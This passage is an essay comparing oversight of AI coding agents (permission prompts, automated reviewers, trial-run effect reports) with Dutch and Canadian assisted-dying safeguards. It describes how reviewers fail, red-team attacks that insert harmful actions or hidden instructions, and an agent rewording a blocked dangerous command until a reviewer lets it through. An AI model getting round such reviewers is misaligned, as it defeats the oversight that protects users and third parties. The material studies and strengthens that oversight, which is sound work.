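Approval fatigue would produce such a decline. But if the position of the dangerous command was not random, part of the decline may reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands while still fresh, so shorter sessions alone would leave most of the problem in place.

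The main limitation of the design is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a prompt and knows better which files matter. A paid tester may also assume, correctly in this case, that nothing in a test environment can do real damage. Professional reviewers with a few important decisions a day could do much better than 13.6%. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to see.

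The comparison also covers only wrongful approvals. Anthropic does not report what share of safe commands the reviewer blocks in this test, and the 89% means little without that figure. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. But these limitations do not easily explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, which is strong evidence against relying on a person to answer a long series of prompts.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is consistent with the results if such reviews are rare and the person knows the system. It is less clear whether the results support another feature, in which Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge a session in which the reviewer has repeatedly blocked actions, using the same kind of prompt that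 the testers mostly approved.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but careful users would also approve most prompts, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Two employees at the hosting company could each receive the 1,000 monthly requests and reject 20. The first reads everything and rejects exactly the 20 mistaken ones. The second rejects every fiftieth request without reading it and catches, on average, 0.4 mistakes. Both approve 98%, so the company can tell them apart only if it knows which requests were mistaken, as Anthropic did in its test. The record on coercion is so hard to interpret because it doesn't show which requests should have been refused.

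Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. This shows that users are willing to say no, but it does not prove that they read plans carefully. They may dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, and plans may contain more to object to. A plan describes what the agent will do in terms that users can compare with what they wanted, while a command often shows only one technical step.

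Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

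These are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the auto mode figure will look better even if auto mode is no safer. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result points in the same direction as the test with paid testers, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

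### Careful people and uninformative questions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents about seven types of action. Of these developers, 64% said they often or very often approved at least one type without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

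Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were not clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and get more approval prompts.

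These habits are self-reported, and the volunteers do not represent developers in general. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because they had been completed too quickly to be credible. If anything, respondents probably understate their carelessness. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of files before and after a change) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review, including destructive commands. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs makes developers more careful or careful developers are more likely to inspect them, though a diff does give them something specific to check.

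A typical approval prompt gives them much less. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents destroying, damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision (some cases had both problems). For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instruction. Among the reports that made clear whether the data could be recovered, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

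People mostly report agents' actions when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fails. They do show two connected ways it fails. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent questions with too little information lead people to stop answering. If so, telling users to pay more attention would not help much, because reading "run the setup script" five times gives them no more information than reading it once.

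### Showing the approver what will happen

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a way to supply the missing information. Their system, CAPER, runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's working environment, without network access, before the approval decision. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which outside addresses it tried to contact, then condenses this into a short report. An AI model reads the report and decides whether to approve the command. If it does, CAPER keeps the changes; otherwise, CAPER restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

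The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a second version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver can't tell the two versions apart from the conversation and the command, and has to examine the tool's code.

| What the AI approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
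|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without the observed effects, the approver could prevent more harm only by becoming more suspicious of every command. Adding the conversation reduced harm but led it to block more safe twins. Adding predictions of what the command would do reduced harm further, but the approver remained uncertain and still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it saw the observed effects, that share fell to 1.0%. In one case, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. The approver blocked it after the report of its effects showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

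Better information did not make up for a weak approver. When a less capable model saw the effects observed in a trial run, wrongful blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The system ran each task only once, and no task involved an attacker who tried to make a tool behave well during the trial run and badly later. A trial run is also useless for actions whose effects leave the sealed environment, such as payments, which a company can't send provisionally.

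The approver in this experiment was always an AI model, so the result doesn't prove that people would improve as much. It does show how much of an approver's error can come from missing information. Missing information may matter even more for people, who rarely have time to open a script and trace what it does. In a larger set of tasks, the reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, about the length of a short email, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw records.

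### Redesigning the hosting company's question

If an employee at the hosting company reviews all 1,000 deletion requests and does as well as the paid testers, they catch 2.7 of the 20 mistakes.

| Catch rate from Anthropic's test | Mistakes caught, of 20 | Wrong deletions that go through |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts, 5% | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| All testers, 13.6% | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Testers early in a session, 17% | 3.4 | 16.6 |
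| Automated reviewer, 89% | 17.8 | 2.2 |

The last row is probably optimistic, because the command alone doesn't reveal which shop the customer meant.

The evidence suggests asking rarely, asking about whole plans and showing the consequences. Asking rarely isn't enough by itself. Under the sorting rule from the previous section, employees see 400 requests a month, including 18 mistakes. If they never tire and catch 17% of the mistakes, they stop about three, hardly more than before. Asking rarely matters because it gives employees time to consider whole plans and their consequences. They would see about 20 requests per working day, which would take one employee an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes each.

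To get approval for a whole plan, the agent first looks everything up without changing anything, then presents the complete job. For the design studio, the plan might be to export the old shop's orders, cancel its web address, and delete the account and its backups. The employee answers once instead of three times. The plan must name the exact account, and the harness must stop the agent if it departs from the plan, because otherwise the approval becomes a standing permission.

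The harness can show the consequences by displaying both shops' database records side by side, with a warning that the deletion is permanent. If the other shop has had no orders for 14 months, the approver should easily notice yesterday's order in account 4471.

Two practices from assisted dying could strengthen the approval question, although nobody appears to have tested either on approvals of agents' actions. Some capacity assessments ask patients to explain the proposed treatment in their own words, because patients can agree without understanding. Similarly, the employee could be required to select the account to be deleted from a list with nothing preselected. Australian doctors speak to the patient alone, and the company could similarly contact the account's owner using details already on file rather than the address that sent the request. Contacting the owner this way would help against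 an employee with a grudge or an intruder who has taken over a mailbox.

The company can also measure whether any of this works. Each month it could mix 50 invented requests, all mistaken, into the real ones and count how many the employees catch. The harness would be set never to carry out an invented deletion. If employees catch 40 of the 50, their true catch rate is probably between about 70% and 90%, a wide range but more than enough to tell whether they are doing better than the testers.

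## Getting an independent second opinion

A second approver is useful only if they catch mistakes the first one missed. A company could require a second opinion before an agent's riskiest actions, just as Dutch law requires one before every euthanasia. The Dutch have done this for more than twenty years, and their records show several ways a second opinion can fail.

### How a Dutch consultation works

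The law allows any independent doctor to act as consultant, but the profession expects the consultant to be a SCEN doctor. The first doctor can't choose a particular one, because the 2023 guideline of the Dutch doctors' federation, KNMG, requires doctors to call a telephone service instead of approaching a SCEN doctor directly. The SCEN doctor normally responds within hours and can visit the patient within days.

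The consultant must not be related to the doctor, share a practice with them, or be their employer, trainer or patient. Two doctors may no longer count as independent if they regularly work together as doctor and consultant. A SCEN doctor may also no longer count as independent after giving the first doctor more than general advice about the case. When two people in a close relationship want to die at the same time, as 60 pairs did in 2025, the RTE requires a different SCEN doctor for each.

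The consultant talks to the doctor, reads the medical file and visits the patient. The file should include specialists' letters, any written request for euthanasia and the reports of earlier consultations. The doctor supplies these documents, but the consultant can ask for more. The consultant's written opinion must record which symptoms the patient finds worst and why the patient can't bear them, so that a reader can follow the reasoning.

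A negative opinion does not bind the first doctor, because KNMG intends the consultation to make doctors reflect on their own judgment. The first doctor also remains responsible for the act. A binding opinion would give the decision to someone who has usually met the patient once. A drawback is that the review committees (RTE) judge only the first doctor, who performs the euthanasia. Until 2026, their code provided for contacting a SCEN doctor who had written a poor report. The committees have removed that passage and now tell the first doctor instead, even though that doctor did not choose the consultant.

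SCEN doctors take a three-day course, according to *Complexities in consultations in case of euthanasia or physician-assisted suicide*. *Euthanasia in Dementia* reports that, to stay certified, they must carry out at least 20 consultations every five years and regularly discuss cases with colleagues. *25 jaar SCEN-artsen spiegelen* (Onwuteaka-Philipsen and Pasman, 2022) summarizes an early evaluation that compared SCEN doctors with other consultants on seven points, such as speaking to the patient, discussing alternatives and writing a report. SCEN doctors met at least six of the seven in 89% of consultations, compared with 48% for other consultants. This is good evidence that SCEN doctors follow a better procedure, but it can't show whether they reach the right answer more often.

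### How often consultants find the criteria unmet

SCEN doctors judged that a case met all the criteria in 78% of consultations in 2004 and 93% in 2021. KNMG's *De kerngetallen uit de spiegelinformatie van SCEN 2022* reports 91% for 2022, with an estimated 10,350 consultations, so consultants gave a negative opinion about 930 times that year.

Approval rates vary with the type of illness. In 2021, consultants found the criteria met in 94% of cancer cases, 88% of psychiatric cases and 85% of dementia cases, but in only 42% of cases where the patient had no serious condition. A shift towards easier cases doesn't explain the rise in the approval rate since 2004, because the share of consultations involving cancer patients, whom consultants approve most often, fell from 84% in 2007 to 70% in 2020.

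Negative opinions may have become less common because doctors learned to call a consultant only when a case is ready, or because consultants became more lenient. The percentages don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters because a consultant who approves nearly everything may be either unnecessary or careless.

Onwuteaka-Philipsen and Pasman also report an analysis of consultations from 2006 to 2009. Consultants were more likely to give a negative opinion when patients had depression, felt their life was complete or did not want to be a burden. The SCEN doctor's characteristics made no difference, which the researchers took as a sign of uniform judgment. Uniformity is fair to patients, since the result shouldn't depend on who is on duty, but it also means a second SCEN doctor may well repeat the first one's mistake.

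A negative opinion can be temporary, as it was for the man with ataxia. The doctor can wait and ask for another visit, drop the request, seek a further opinion, or go ahead and defend that decision to the committee. The SCEN figures don't show how often doctors do each of these. In 2022 there were about 1,630 more consultations than reported cases of euthanasia. Some of the extra consultations were for patients who saw a consultant twice, changed their minds or died before euthanasia, so we can't tell from the difference how many negative opinions stopped a euthanasia.

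### Disagreement in psychiatric cases

The requirement for an independent expert to assess the patient in psychiatric cases goes back to a 1994 ruling by the Dutch Supreme Court. *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* (van Veen, Widdershoven and colleagues, 2022) describes the case, in which a psychiatrist named Chabot helped a 50-year-old woman to die after both her sons had died. Chabot said he had consulted seven colleagues, but none of them had examined her. The court accepted that psychiatric suffering could justify assisted dying, but it found him guilty of assisting a suicide and imposed no penalty.

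The committees now expect an independent psychiatrist to assess the patient's decision-making capacity, the prospect of improvement and the alternatives. The doctor can consult a psychiatrist as well as the usual SCEN doctor, or consult one SCEN doctor who is also a psychiatrist.

Practice has not always met this standard. *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands* (Kim, De Vries and Peteet, 2016) reviewed 66 case summaries that the committees published for 2011 to 2014. Doctors disagreed with one another in 16 cases (24%), and seven cases (11%) had no independent psychiatric input. The committees found a breach in only one of the 66 cases.

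A consultant who never disagreed would add nothing, so the 16 disagreements are not failures in themselves. But every patient in the review died by euthanasia or assisted suicide, so a doctor went ahead after each disagreement, and the summaries leave out any case in which a consultant's doubts persuaded the doctor to stop. The seven cases without independent psychiatric input are more troubling, because no independent expert had checked whether the disorder was affecting the patient's judgment.

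Bosma and colleagues studied 72 published psychiatric cases from 2017 to 2022. The committees had found breaches in 11, all concerning the independent doctor or psychiatrist. In seven of these, the doctor had not consulted an independent psychiatrist. In another, two psychiatrists had assessed the patient, but nobody had given an opinion on criterion (c), whether the patient was properly informed. That doctor thought another consultation would burden the patient and be only a formality.

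In the last three, a psychiatrist went ahead despite a colleague's negative opinion and without convincing reasons. One of these psychiatrists had consulted two others. The first was not convinced that the suffering was unbearable but wrote a very short report. The second explained clearly why euthanasia should not take place. The doctor did not ask for a third opinion, partly because he did not want to seem like he was "shopping around" for a favorable one. The committee replied that he should certainly have asked for one, to protect himself from tunnel vision.

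In a 2022 case, a psychiatrist found that the patient lacked capacity, but a second consultant, who was not a psychiatrist, found that all the criteria were met. The doctor called this a difference of interpretation, and the committee found a breach. Committees have not always examined such conflicts so thoroughly. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability* (Tuffrey-Wijne, Curfs and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2013 case in which a psychiatrist found that a woman in her seventies lacked capacity and a SCEN doctor disagreed. The committee asked the performing doctor and the SCEN doctor to explain themselves, but it did not question the psychiatrist.

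### Looking for a more willing doctor

The telephone service makes it hard for a doctor to pick a lenient consultant, but Dutch law allows a patient to look for a more willing doctor. Doctors who refuse sometimes refer the patient to a colleague or to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie. Of the 66 patients in the review by Kim and colleagues, 18 died with the help of a doctor who was new to them, and 14 of those doctors worked for the centre, then called the End-of-Life Clinic. In 2025 the centre's doctors handled 14% of all reported cases and 55% of the psychiatric ones.

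Part of the objection is arithmetic. Suppose a patient does not meet the criteria and each doctor has a 5% chance of wrongly saying yes. If five doctors judge the case independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Letting the patient keep trying can therefore make the procedure lax overall, even if each assessment is strict.

The same arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion when the refusals are wrong. Suppose a patient meets every criterion, but half of all doctors would refuse because they object to euthanasia or find the case too difficult. A patient who asks one doctor has a 50% chance of being wrongly refused, while the chance that five doctors all refuse is 3%.

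A doctor's refusal of a psychiatric request is often weak evidence about the patient. According to Bosma and colleagues, 64% of Dutch doctors cannot imagine ever performing euthanasia for a psychiatric disorder. The RTE's 2025 report describes a woman in her fifties with schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of schizophrenia with a mood disorder. More than forty years of treatment had not helped her enough. Her family doctor and her psychiatrist felt unable to carry out her request, so they referred her to the centre. A doctor there spoke to her five times over a year and consulted an independent psychiatrist and a separate consultant. The committee had no doubt that the case met the criteria.

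The centre granted only 10% of the psychiatric requests it received between 2017 and 2022. An earlier study of 1,308 of its files, cited by van Veen and colleagues, found that the centre had refused 68% of psychiatric requests and that patients had withdrawn another 20%. Eight patients died by suicide after a refusal. These figures can't show which refusals were right, but they make it hard to assume that refusal is harmless.

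Changing doctors therefore seems defensible as long as the new doctor and consultant learn of every earlier refusal and the reasons for it. The KNMG guideline partly provides for this by treating earlier consultation reports as part of the file. But if a family doctor refused without calling a consultant, there is no such report.

### Two consultations the committees faulted

The RTE expects the consultant to spend at least part of the visit alone with the patient. The doctor who will perform the euthanasia must not be in the room at all. Relatives may stay throughout only in exceptional cases, such as when the patient would otherwise panic or can't speak clearly enough, and they must not interfere. Marie-José Burger, an ethicist on one of the committees, explains in the RTE's report that eye contact with a relative or the doctor can be enough to stop a patient from speaking freely. The patient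 may think death is best for everyone or not want to go back on an earlier choice.

In 2025 the committees noticed that consultants regularly failed to speak to patients alone. The performing doctor sat in on several of these conversations, and in one case the committee found a breach for that reason. The patient was a woman in her eighties with Alzheimer's disease who still had capacity. Her doctor at the nursing home wanted to introduce the consultant because a stranger might intimidate her. He had planned to leave after the introduction but stayed out of professional interest, with the consultant's permission. He kept silent, but several times the woman looked at him questioningly when the consultant asked her something.

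The committee didn't doubt the doctor's good intentions, but it concluded that his presence might have influenced the patient and had limited her freedom to change her mind. It also found that the two doctors had in effect acted together, so the consultant could not form his opinion without interference.

The other case concerned a woman in her fifties with complex post-traumatic stress disorder and autism. A previous clinician had asked a psychiatrist for a second opinion before changing jobs. The doctor who took over the request, also a psychiatrist, knew the first psychiatrist privately and often worked with him. The patient firmly refused to see anyone new, so her current clinician asked the first psychiatrist for an update. He examined her again and confirmed his earlier view, and the clinician passed his brief answer to the doctor. The doctor never discussed the case with him, to preserve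 his independence.

The committee accepted that the psychiatrist could reach his own judgment, because nothing showed that he knew his friend would perform the euthanasia. It still found a breach, because a doctor is supposed to test her conviction against the psychiatrist's findings, which requires direct contact. Because they were friends, he would have lost his independence if they had spoken. The committee noted that a SCEN doctor who was also a psychiatrist could have done both jobs in one visit.

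A second reviewer who confers with the first too early is likely to adopt the first one's view. But if the two never confer, the first may ignore a finding that would have changed the decision. A company could avoid both problems by having the reviewers record their answers separately and then discuss any differences.

### The same mistakes twice

The committees consider a consultant independent if that person can form their own opinion. This is necessary, but two people can reason separately and still be wrong in the same cases. For preventing wrong approvals, reviewers are independent to the extent that they make mistakes in different cases.

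If the first reviewer catches a share *a* of the mistakes, and the second catches a share *s* of those the first missed, then together they catch a share *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*. The important number is *s*, and the second reviewer's overall catch rate can be a poor guide to it.

Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers shows the difference, because both a tester and the automated reviewer judged each dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The other entries in this table are calculated by subtraction.

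| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer alone caught 89.0% of the commands. If a block by either the reviewer or the testers had been enough to stop a command, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%.

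Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the AI reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such tests. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

A weak second reviewer could still have been valuable. The testers caught only 13.6% of the commands, but that was 143 commands, more than the 116 that the automated reviewer missed. If the 143 had included all 116, nothing would have got through. A company should therefore measure how many of the first reviewer's misses its employees catch.

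### Choosing a second reviewer for an agent

The most promising way to keep a second reviewer from making the same mistakes as the first is to give them different information. A Dutch consultant depends on the first doctor for documents but also sees the patient in person, and could notice a hesitation that isn't in the file. Similarly, a second reviewer at the hosting company should not rely on the agent's summary of which shop is the old one.

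Some evidence suggests that reviewers catch more mistakes when they have more information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's automated reviewer by inserting harmful actions into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The test compared two versions of one reviewer, not two independent reviewers, but it suggests that many of the original misses came from a lack of facts.

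The agent must not choose its reviewer, just as the Dutch doctor can't choose the consultant. It should also be unable to keep asking until one agrees. If an automated reviewer missed 11% of dangerous commands at random, an agent that tried five wordings of the same dangerous command would get at least one through 44% of the time. Real misses are probably not random, so the true figure could be much lower. The harness can prevent most of this by attaching every earlier refusal to the agent's next request, even if that request would reach the same result by another route. An employee could still overturn a wrong refusal after reading the reasons for it.

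Some actions need review by a specialist. A psychiatrist may recognize a disorder that a family doctor misses, and doctors are advised to consult two colleagues in cases of advanced dementia. A company might have a database engineer review changes to a database's structure and a fraud investigator review unusual payments. Automated reviewers can specialize too. Claude Code reviews commands and also scans web pages and files for hidden instructions that could take over the agent.

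Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested this protection with 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attacks succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. We can't tell much from this about how much the extra checks contributed, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without them. The comparison is more useful for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded without a reviewer and 42 (5.83%) succeeded with OpenAI's automated reviewer. The second check therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

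The European Union's AI Act includes a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name. The organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Checking separately stops one person from simply following the other, but the rule allows both to rely on the same information, and two people who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph can easily make the same mistake.

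Suppose the hosting company has an automated reviewer check all 1,000 monthly deletion requests, and the reviewer does as well as in Anthropic's test. It lets through 2.2 of the 20 mistakes. The company then adds an employee who reads every request the reviewer approved.

| Share of the reviewer's misses that the employee catches | Wrong deletions left, of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0% (no employee) | 2.2 |
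| 5.2% (the testers' actual rate) | 2.1 |
| 13.6% (if mistakes were unrelated) | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.1 |

An employee who performs like the testers saves about one account every nine months, so about two of the 20 mistakes remain each month. The work is also more monotonous than the first reviewer's, because once that reviewer has removed the mistakes it can recognize, only about one in 450 of the requests that reach the employee is wrong, and those are the hardest to spot.

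The company would do better to ask the owners of the 400 accounts in use. If their answers exposed three-quarters of the remaining mistakes in those accounts, about 0.7 wrong deletions a month would be left across all 1,000 requests. The three-quarters figure is an assumption that the company would have to check by measurement.

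## Setting a waiting period

A waiting period is a minimum time that must pass between a request or approval and the act. It gives doubts and mistakes time to surface, since a reviewer sees a request at only one moment. A patient who convinces a consultant on Monday may feel differently a week later, and a customer may discover a mistaken deletion only when the website disappears. Dutch law sets no waiting period. Many other assisted-dying laws set one, but legislators in North America have shortened several of these periods, partly because patients were dying before the time was up.

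### What a wait is for

A waiting period can test whether a wish lasts, give other people time to object, or give assessors time to check the case. To test a wish, someone has to ask again at the end, as Oregon's doctors do. Time to object is useful only if the people affected know about the plan and can stop it. It matters less in assisted dying, where relatives generally can't veto the death, than for AI agents, whose mistakes often harm third parties. If the wait is for checks, a period fixed by law wastes time when it is longer than the checks need and cuts them short when it is shorter.

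When the clock starts often indicates what legislators wanted the waiting period to do. Oregon counts the days between two requests. For patients whose death is not reasonably foreseeable, Canada counts at least 90 days from the start of the first assessment, so the wait overlaps with the assessments. *Care considerations in medical assistance in dying for persons with mental illness* (Stergiopoulos, Bastidas-Bilbao and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules that accompany this wait. If neither assessor has expertise in the patient's condition, they must consult someone who does. The assessors must also agree that the patient has seriously considered all reasonable means of relief.

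A waiting period that overlaps with the rest of the procedure adds less delay than its full length. If the rest of the procedure takes *T* days and the law requires a wait of *W* days, the law adds *W* − *T* days, or none if *T* is longer. Canada's 90-day rule would delay a patient whose assessments take 60 days by 30 days. It would not have delayed the Dutch man with ataxia, because the consultant first visited him about six months before he died.

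### From no wait to 90 days

| Place | Minimum wait | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | None | |
| Canada, death foreseeable | None since 2021, previously 10 days | Signed request and act |
| California | 48 hours, previously 15 days | Two spoken requests |
| Washington State | 7 days, previously 15 | Requests |
| Victoria | 9 days | First and final requests |
| Oregon | 15 days | Two spoken requests |
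| Belgium, death not expected soon | One month | Written request and act |
| Austria | 12 weeks | First medical consultation and signed declaration |
| Canada, death not foreseeable | 90 days | First assessment and act |

Many of these rules have exceptions. Austria's wait drops from twelve weeks to two weeks for patients in the terminal phase. Canada's assessors can shorten the 90 days if they have finished their assessments and believe the patient is about to lose capacity. In Maine, according to the campaign group Death with Dignity, an amendment lets doctors waive up to 10 days of a 17-day wait. Philomath News' *Oregon bill would reduce administrative burden for patients seeking physician assisted death* describes a proposal to cut Oregon's wait to seven days.

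Waiting periods range from nothing to three months among laws with similar aims, which suggests that their lengths come more from political compromise than from measurement. Part of the variation makes sense, because the longest waits apply mostly to people who aren't about to die, and a month's delay carries less risk that they will die before the wait ends.

### Canada before and after the ten-day rule

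Canada's 2016 law required ten clear days between the signing of a written request and the assisted death. The two assessors could shorten the wait if they agreed that the patient was about to die or lose capacity. In 2020, the last full year of the rule, they did so in 34.3% of assisted deaths, or about 2,500 cases, according to Health Canada's *Second Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada 2020*. The ten-day wait was a poor fit for these patients, since the assessors cited loss of capacity in 87.4% of the cases and imminent death in 50.1%, often giving both reasons.

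Parliament abolished the ten-day waiting period for foreseeable deaths in March 2021. The table compares figures for 2020 with those for 2024 from Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025). The 2024 figures were still the latest national data in June 2026 (Ireland, *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada*, 2026).

| Outcome of request | 2020, ten-day wait | 2024, foreseeable death, no minimum | 2024, other cases, 90 days |
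|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted death | 7,384 (78.8%) | 15,767 (77.3%) | 732 (59.4%) |
| Died of another cause first | 1,193 (12.7%) | 3,643 (17.9%) | 64 (5.2%) |
| Withdrew | 232 (2.5%) | 402 (2.0%) | 116 (9.4%) |
| Found ineligible | 566 (6.0%) | 587 (2.9%) | 321 (26.0%) |
| Total | 9,375 | 20,399 | 1,233 |

Comparing Health Canada's figures for 2020 and 2024 can't show whether abolishing the waiting period reduced or increased deaths among those waiting. A larger share of dying patients died before receiving assistance in 2024, but Health Canada had changed how it counts. In 2020 it counted only written requests and required clinicians to report other outcomes only within 90 days of the request. In 2024 it counted every outcome reported that year, however old the request. The 2024 figures also leave out 903 requests that clinicians never assigned to either group, including 310 from people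 who died and 174 from people who withdrew.

The reasons clinicians gave in 2024 for patients dying before an assisted death are more informative. Of these patients, 1,661 had never chosen a date, and half of that group lived more than 45 days after their request. Another 1,502 had been found eligible but died before their appointment, typically 19 days after their request. Another 752 died before their assessments were finished. Health Canada suggests that some services may respond too slowly, but that approval may also comfort people who are unsure whether they will use it. Both can happen without a statutory wait, so some of the 1,193 patients who died before an assisted death in 2020 would probably have done so even without one.

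Of the 2024 cases, 107 resulted from loss of capacity in patients who had not signed a waiver of final consent, which Parliament introduced in 2021. The 2020 report has no matching figure. It records that 37.1% of ineligible patients couldn't make healthcare decisions, but some of them may have lacked capacity from the start.

Patients with a 90-day minimum wait withdrew their requests more than four times as often as those without a minimum. The longer wait may not be why, because these patients have different illnesses, usually have more time left and undergo stricter assessment. Whatever benefit the wait brought, only 64 of them died before receiving an assisted death, far fewer than in the group without a minimum.

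Ninety days may also be too short for assessors to do what they are supposed to do in that time. *Navigating medical assistance in dying from Bill C-14 to Bill C-7* (Pesut, Thorne and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 50 nurses and nurse practitioners. One said that some specialists in her area had waiting lists longer than 90 days, and the paper gives the example of a six-month wait for a pain clinic. A patient could therefore complete the legal wait before seeing the person most likely to relieve the suffering.

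### Refusing pain relief to stay capable

Under the 2016 law, patients also had to confirm their consent immediately before receiving the drug, so anyone who lost capacity during the ten-day wait lost access. Some patients made great efforts to avoid this.

Variath, Peter and colleagues (2022), in *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients' loss of decision-making capacity*, interviewed 30 Canadian clinicians who had seen patients lose capacity after being found eligible for an assisted death. They described patients who refused pain relief or took too little of it because they feared becoming confused. Some staff withheld it too. One coordinator recalled nurses stopping patients' long-acting painkillers, although she said these drugs did not affect capacity. Another clinician told patients that good pain control was unlikely to make them lose capacity, but that severe pain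 could. Some clinicians gave fluids or steroids to make patients lucid enough to consent to an assisted death.

The exception for patients at risk didn't solve this, because clinicians found loss of capacity hard to predict, especially with brain cancers. One palliative care provider visited very sick patients every day to watch for changes. Another clinician dreaded asking a colleague to agree to an earlier date, in case the colleague suspected him of moving it to fit in a golf game. When clinicians did hurry, they had less time to assess patients thoroughly and prepare families, so the exception weakened other parts of the procedure.

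The nurses whom Pesut and colleagues interviewed said the ten-day wait and the final consent were the hardest safeguards to apply. They worried most that patients were choosing to die earlier than they wanted, while they still had capacity. In such cases, rules meant to prevent a premature death would have caused one. The nurses had seen clinicians regularly waive the wait, and sometimes give the injection when the patient's ability to consent had become questionable. Most considered this ethical in the circumstances. Their accounts also suggest that people who regard one safeguard as cruel may start to bend others.

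Patients had mixed experiences of the ten-day wait. Oczkowski, Crawshaw and colleagues (2021) spoke to 21 patients and 17 relatives for *How can we improve the experiences of patients and families*. One patient called the wait "a punishment," while others used it to settle their estates, reflect or help relatives accept the decision. Of the 24 patients they recruited, ten wanted to die within a week, nine preferred a later date and five had no preference. The ten-day rule would have delayed those who wanted to die within a week and made little difference to most of the others.

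These interviews can't show how common the problems were. Variath and colleagues sought clinicians with experience of capacity loss, and most of the nurses supported assisted dying. But several independent groups of participants described patients or families withholding pain relief, so this was probably more than a rare misunderstanding.

### Oregon's exemption and California's 48 hours

In 2025, Oregon's exemption for patients near death covered 30% of those who received a prescription, or about 190 people. That is close to the share of Canadian cases in which assessors shortened the ten-day wait. Oregon's published figures include only people who received a prescription, so they don't show how many others died, lost capacity or changed their minds while waiting.

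In January 2022, California shortened the wait between a patient's two spoken requests from 15 days to 48 hours for everyone. CBS News' *California Moves To Extend, Streamline Assisted Death Law* quotes state legislator Jim Wood as saying that some well-intentioned parts of the law had become barriers for terminally ill patients. Disability Rights California and the California Catholic Conference opposed the bill, according to ABC10.

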